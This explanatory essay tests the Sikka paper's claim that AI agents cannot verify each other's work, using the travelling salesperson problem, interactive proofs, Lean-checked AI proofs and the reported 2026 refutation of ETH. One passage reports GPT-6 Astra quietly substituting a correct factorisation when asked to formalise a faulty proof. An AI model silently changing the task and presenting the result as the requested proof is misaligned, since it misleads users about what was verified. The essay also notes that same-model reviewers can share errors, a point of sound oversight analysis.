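How much of the Sikka paper's claim about agents still holds depends on what "LLM-based agent" means. It could mean a model that receives an agent's task and has to answer without help. The paper's discussion supports this reading, as does Vishal Sikka's phrase "a pure LLM". On this reading, the claim about agents adds nothing to the claim about models, and it doesn't cover the products the press wrote about.

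If it means those products, as the examples of filing taxes and running equipment suggest, the theorem is false. The modified version of D and the run through the Towers of Hanoi are both counterexamples.

A weaker claim still holds. However good its tools are, an agent depends on a model to choose each step, and the model has limited computation for each choice. In the arithmetic test, GLM4.5-air chose the wrong operator in 60 expressions, although it only had to apply the usual order of operations. An interpreter would not have prevented these errors, because it would have calculated whichever step the model chose.

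## Checking that a tour is the shortest: whether one agent can verify another

Sikka and Sikka argue that using a second agent to catch the first one's wrong steps won't work in general, because checking a task is often harder than doing it. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, in which an agent gets the distances between some cities and has to find the shortest route that visits each city once and returns to the start. If the agent proposes a route through 20 cities, a checker has to confirm that no other route is shorter.

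A tour of 20 cities with a fixed starting point has 19 choices for the next stop, then 18, and so on. This counts each route twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that compared a billion routes per second would need almost two years to check them all. The small model that Sikka and Sikka measured performs only about 109 billion operations in one pass, so they conclude that agents can't in general check each other's work.

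### Ruling out the better methods

The figure depends on Sikka and Sikka's assumption that the checker must work "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations". Under that condition, they say, it has to compare the proposed route with every other route.

That doesn't follow even under their condition. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method that uses none of those things and still avoids nearly all the comparisons. Suppose a route starts in Paris and its first ten stops are ten particular cities, with Rome tenth. The nine cities before Rome can come in 362,880 different orders. But the best way to continue from Rome depends only on which cities remain, so only the shortest of those orders can be part of the shortest route, and a program can discard the rest. It does this for every group of cities and every possible last stop, starting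 with groups of one city and adding one city at a time.

For n cities this takes about n² × 2^n steps. The last column below assumes a prompt with one token for each distance.

| Cities | Routes | Held–Karp steps | Operations in one pass of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 102,400 | 3 × 10^11 |
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^12 |
| 30 | 4 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^12 |
| 40 | 1 × 10^46 | 2 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^12 |

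For 20 cities, the method needs less than half a per cent of the 109 billion operations that the pass takes for even a 17-token prompt. Somewhere between 30 and 40 cities, it starts to need more operations than the pass. Beyond that, counting operations would support Sikka and Sikka if no much faster method existed, but nobody has proved that none does.

A model still probably can't do the check in one pass, even for 20 cities. In the Held–Karp method, the results for groups of ten cities depend on the results for groups of nine, and so on, so the method takes 19 rounds in a row. The number of rounds grows with the number of cities, while the number of layers stays the same. The model is also short of space, since the largest round has about 924,000 results, but for a prompt of 190 distances the vectors in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B contain only about 584,000 numbers. And if some fixed model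 could do the check in one pass for every number of cities, P would equal NP. An agent with a code interpreter can do the check for 20 cities by running the Held–Karp method in a short Python program, which takes a minute or so.

An article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* made the same kind of mistake about exhaustive search. It claimed to prove that SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, can't be solved much faster than by trying every choice. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) object that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Sikka and Sikka, by contrast, state their assumption openly.

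### Shorter than 2,000 kilometres, or the shortest

A checker can easily tell whether a proposed route is shorter than 2,000 kilometres by adding up its 20 distances. Finding such a route can be much harder. The same can be true of other problems in NP, such as finding 300 people who are all friends with one another.

Whether a route is the shortest possible depends on all the other routes. In the 1970s Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved that recognising a route that isn't the shortest is as hard as any problem in NP. If every shortest route had short, easily checked evidence that it is the shortest, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have such evidence too. Most theorists doubt this, though nobody has ruled it out. Sikka and Sikka deserve credit for choosing this version, because the usual reply that checking is easier than solving doesn't apply to it.

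A checker can still be useful here. If the proposed route isn't the shortest, a single shorter one proves it.

There is also often good evidence that a route *is* the shortest. Take five towns with these distances:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| B | | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | | | 4 | 7 |
| D | | | | 3 |

An agent proposes the route A–B–C–D–E–A, which has length 18, and adds a number for each town: 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C, 1 for D and 2 for E. The checker confirms that every distance in the table is at least the sum of the two towns' numbers. For A and C, for example, the distance is 6 and the sum is 4. Every route uses two roads at each town, so its length is at least twice the sum of the five numbers, or 2 × 9 = 18. Therefore, no route can be shorter than the proposed one. For 20 towns, this kind of check takes 190 comparisons.

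One can picture each number as the radius of a disc around a town. The discs don't overlap, and any route must enter and leave each one.

For most maps, even the best discs leave a gap between the bound and the length of the shortest route. Solvers, programs built for such problems, narrow this gap by drawing bands around whole groups of towns, which a route must also cross at least twice. They also add more complicated conditions of the same kind. If a gap remains, the solver picks a road and considers the routes that use it separately from those that don't. It proves a bound for each case and splits the cases again where necessary. The result is a tree of cases, and a much simpler program can check the bound for each one.

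In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues used this approach to prove that a route through 85,900 points from a microchip layout was the shortest. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The computation took over 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. In 2009 the team published data and a program that others could use to check the result.

Success on one map doesn't guarantee success on another, and on some inputs the tree of cases could become far too large. Fortnow writes that P ≠ NP could well be true while solvers and neural networks work fine on the problems people care about.

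### If the checker can ask questions

A checker can sometimes verify work without short evidence by questioning the agent that did it. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan proved that a checker limited to a polynomial number of steps can verify claims like "no route is shorter" this way.

The checker first turns the claim into a statement about a sum with an enormous number of terms, all depending on the same list of variables, for instance that the number of shorter routes is zero. The other agent, which must be able to compute such sums, gives a short formula for how the total depends on the first variable. The checker tests whether the formula agrees with the claimed total, replaces that variable with a random number, and asks for a formula for the next one. After the last variable, one value is left, which the checker can compute alone. An agent that gave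 a false total has to give false formulas in later rounds to stay consistent, and the final value almost certainly exposes it. As in Freivalds' check of a matrix product, random numbers let the checker avoid repeating the calculation.

The agent that answers the questions may still need exponential computation, so this method is impractical for planning deliveries. But the corollary assumes that a checker must, in general, do at least as much work as the task requires, and the 1990 theorem shows that this is false even for the example Sikka and Sikka chose.

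### When the corollary holds

If a checker gets only a "yes" or "no", with no evidence and nobody to question, checking is as hard as solving, because a checker that could always tell whether "yes" is right could solve the problem by itself. Some problems solvable in cubic time, such as the artificial problem D that no fast program can solve, are beyond any fixed model in one pass, so a one-pass checker can't verify bare answers to them either. Nor can a checker with tools if the problem provably takes more time than the checker has.

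Sikka and Sikka consider software an especially important case because writing and verifying programs is among the most common uses of language models. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Therefore no agent or human reviewer can check every possible program, regardless of their tools or how much time they have.

But what a checker can do depends a good deal on what the other agent has to deliver. Instead of an arbitrary program, that agent can write one whose loops all run a fixed number of times, so anyone can see that it stops, or it can supply a proof that the program does what it should.

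### AI proofs and the program that checks them

Mathematics now has a working system of this kind. In a proof written in Lean, a proof-checking language, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. The kernel isn't a language model, and it doesn't have to find the proof.

It can also handle proofs that are too long for anyone to want to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the theorem that Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

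In October 2026, AI systems used Lean to check a result about how hard search is. 3-SAT is a search problem with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting satisfies all the rules. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so trying them all takes about 2^n steps.

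In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Under the strong version, SETH, rules can name more than three switches, and the time needed gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as the rules get longer.

OpenAI refuted both on 26 October. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm takes about 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every c the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. It works for rules of any fixed length and also counts the settings that satisfy them all.

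Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also checked in Lean. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. It wrote 14 million tokens in the process, over a hundred times the maximum length of a single response from Claude Fable 5.2.

People have since written simpler proofs. John D. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) on an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who came up with the main ideas themselves and used ChatGPT to explore definitions and proof approaches.

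### What the refutation changes

Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer work. A related assumption about shortest paths was disproved in the same month.

| Claim | Assumption behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding k mutual friends among n people takes n to a power that grows in proportion to k | ETH | Lost its support |
| Among n long lists of 0s and 1s, finding two that never have a 1 in the same place takes about n² steps | SETH | Lost its support |
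| Computing attention over N tokens takes about N² steps | SETH | Lost its support |
| Finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | The problem's own hypothesis | False |
| The travelling salesperson problem takes about 2^n steps | None, but no known method is much faster | Unchanged |

Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true. Attention may still require quadratic time, but SETH is no longer a reason to think so. The Sikka paper's theorem never depended on SETH, so the refutation does not affect it.

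The shortest-paths result bears on the paper more directly, because Sikka and Sikka give the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which solves that problem, as an example of a cubic task. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams present an AI-found method that takes about n^2.9995 steps for n places if the distances are whole numbers of moderate size. With 1,000 places that saves only 0.3 per cent, even ignoring constant factors, but it shows that the task isn't inherently cubic.

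The main evidence for these assumptions was that many people had looked for better methods and found none. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, says this is worth noting but is not mathematical evidence. He suggests replacing the refuted assumptions with weaker ones, at least until an AI refutes those too. A claim that a checker must look at every route has even less support, because a better method was published in 1962.

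The new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesperson problem. One can translate the problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the saving disappears. Fortnow notes that fast enough methods for all of NP would require a far larger improvement on 3-SAT.

The algorithm also has no practical use on 3-SAT. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no input that large would fit into a computer's memory.

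P versus NP remains open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a human or a machine. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails on a problem like finding 300 mutual friends, which includes showing that no set of weights lets a neural network solve it. Until someone proves this, finding a shortest route may be not much harder than checking a route's length.

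### What Lean doesn't check

Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the rules, but someone still has to check that it is the right statement. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch says he worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or AI systems coding a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one they meant.

Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement of the ETH result and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. This check took a human expert, but a statement is much shorter than its proof. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), the human author likewise checked the main definitions and statements, while AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI found the proofs, wrote them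 in Lean and reviewed each other's work.

Other teams also use AI systems for this comparison. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes AI audits that compared the formal definitions, conditions and conclusions with the written ones. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that other instances of the same models reviewed the Lean proof and that AI models compared it with the printed one. Copies of a model may well misread a definition in the same way. Lean would catch an invalid step whichever model wrote it, but it can't catch a shared misunderstanding of what the theorem should say.

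The written proof can also be wrong when the formal one is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. Asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted a proof that was not the one the user had asked about.

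Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written version uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that readers can't rely on Lean to confirm the intermediate arguments in the paper.

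A reader also needs those arguments to learn anything from the proof. Xu Yue (2026) reports in China Science Daily that Impagliazzo called the first version of the ETH proof that OpenAI sent him "completely unreadable". He, Paturi and Ryan Williams helped produce a clearer version before its release, and they plan to write one that people can follow throughout.

Most tasks given to agents are harder to state formally than a theorem. A solver can prove that no delivery route is shorter according to a table of distances, but it can't prove that the table is up to date or that the customer wanted the shortest route rather than the fastest. For a reply to a complaint, there is no agreed statement to prove. A checking agent can look for particular faults, such as a wrong order number or a refund the company doesn't offer, but it can only give a second opinion on whether the reply is good. If it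 runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the reply, the two may well agree for the wrong reasons.
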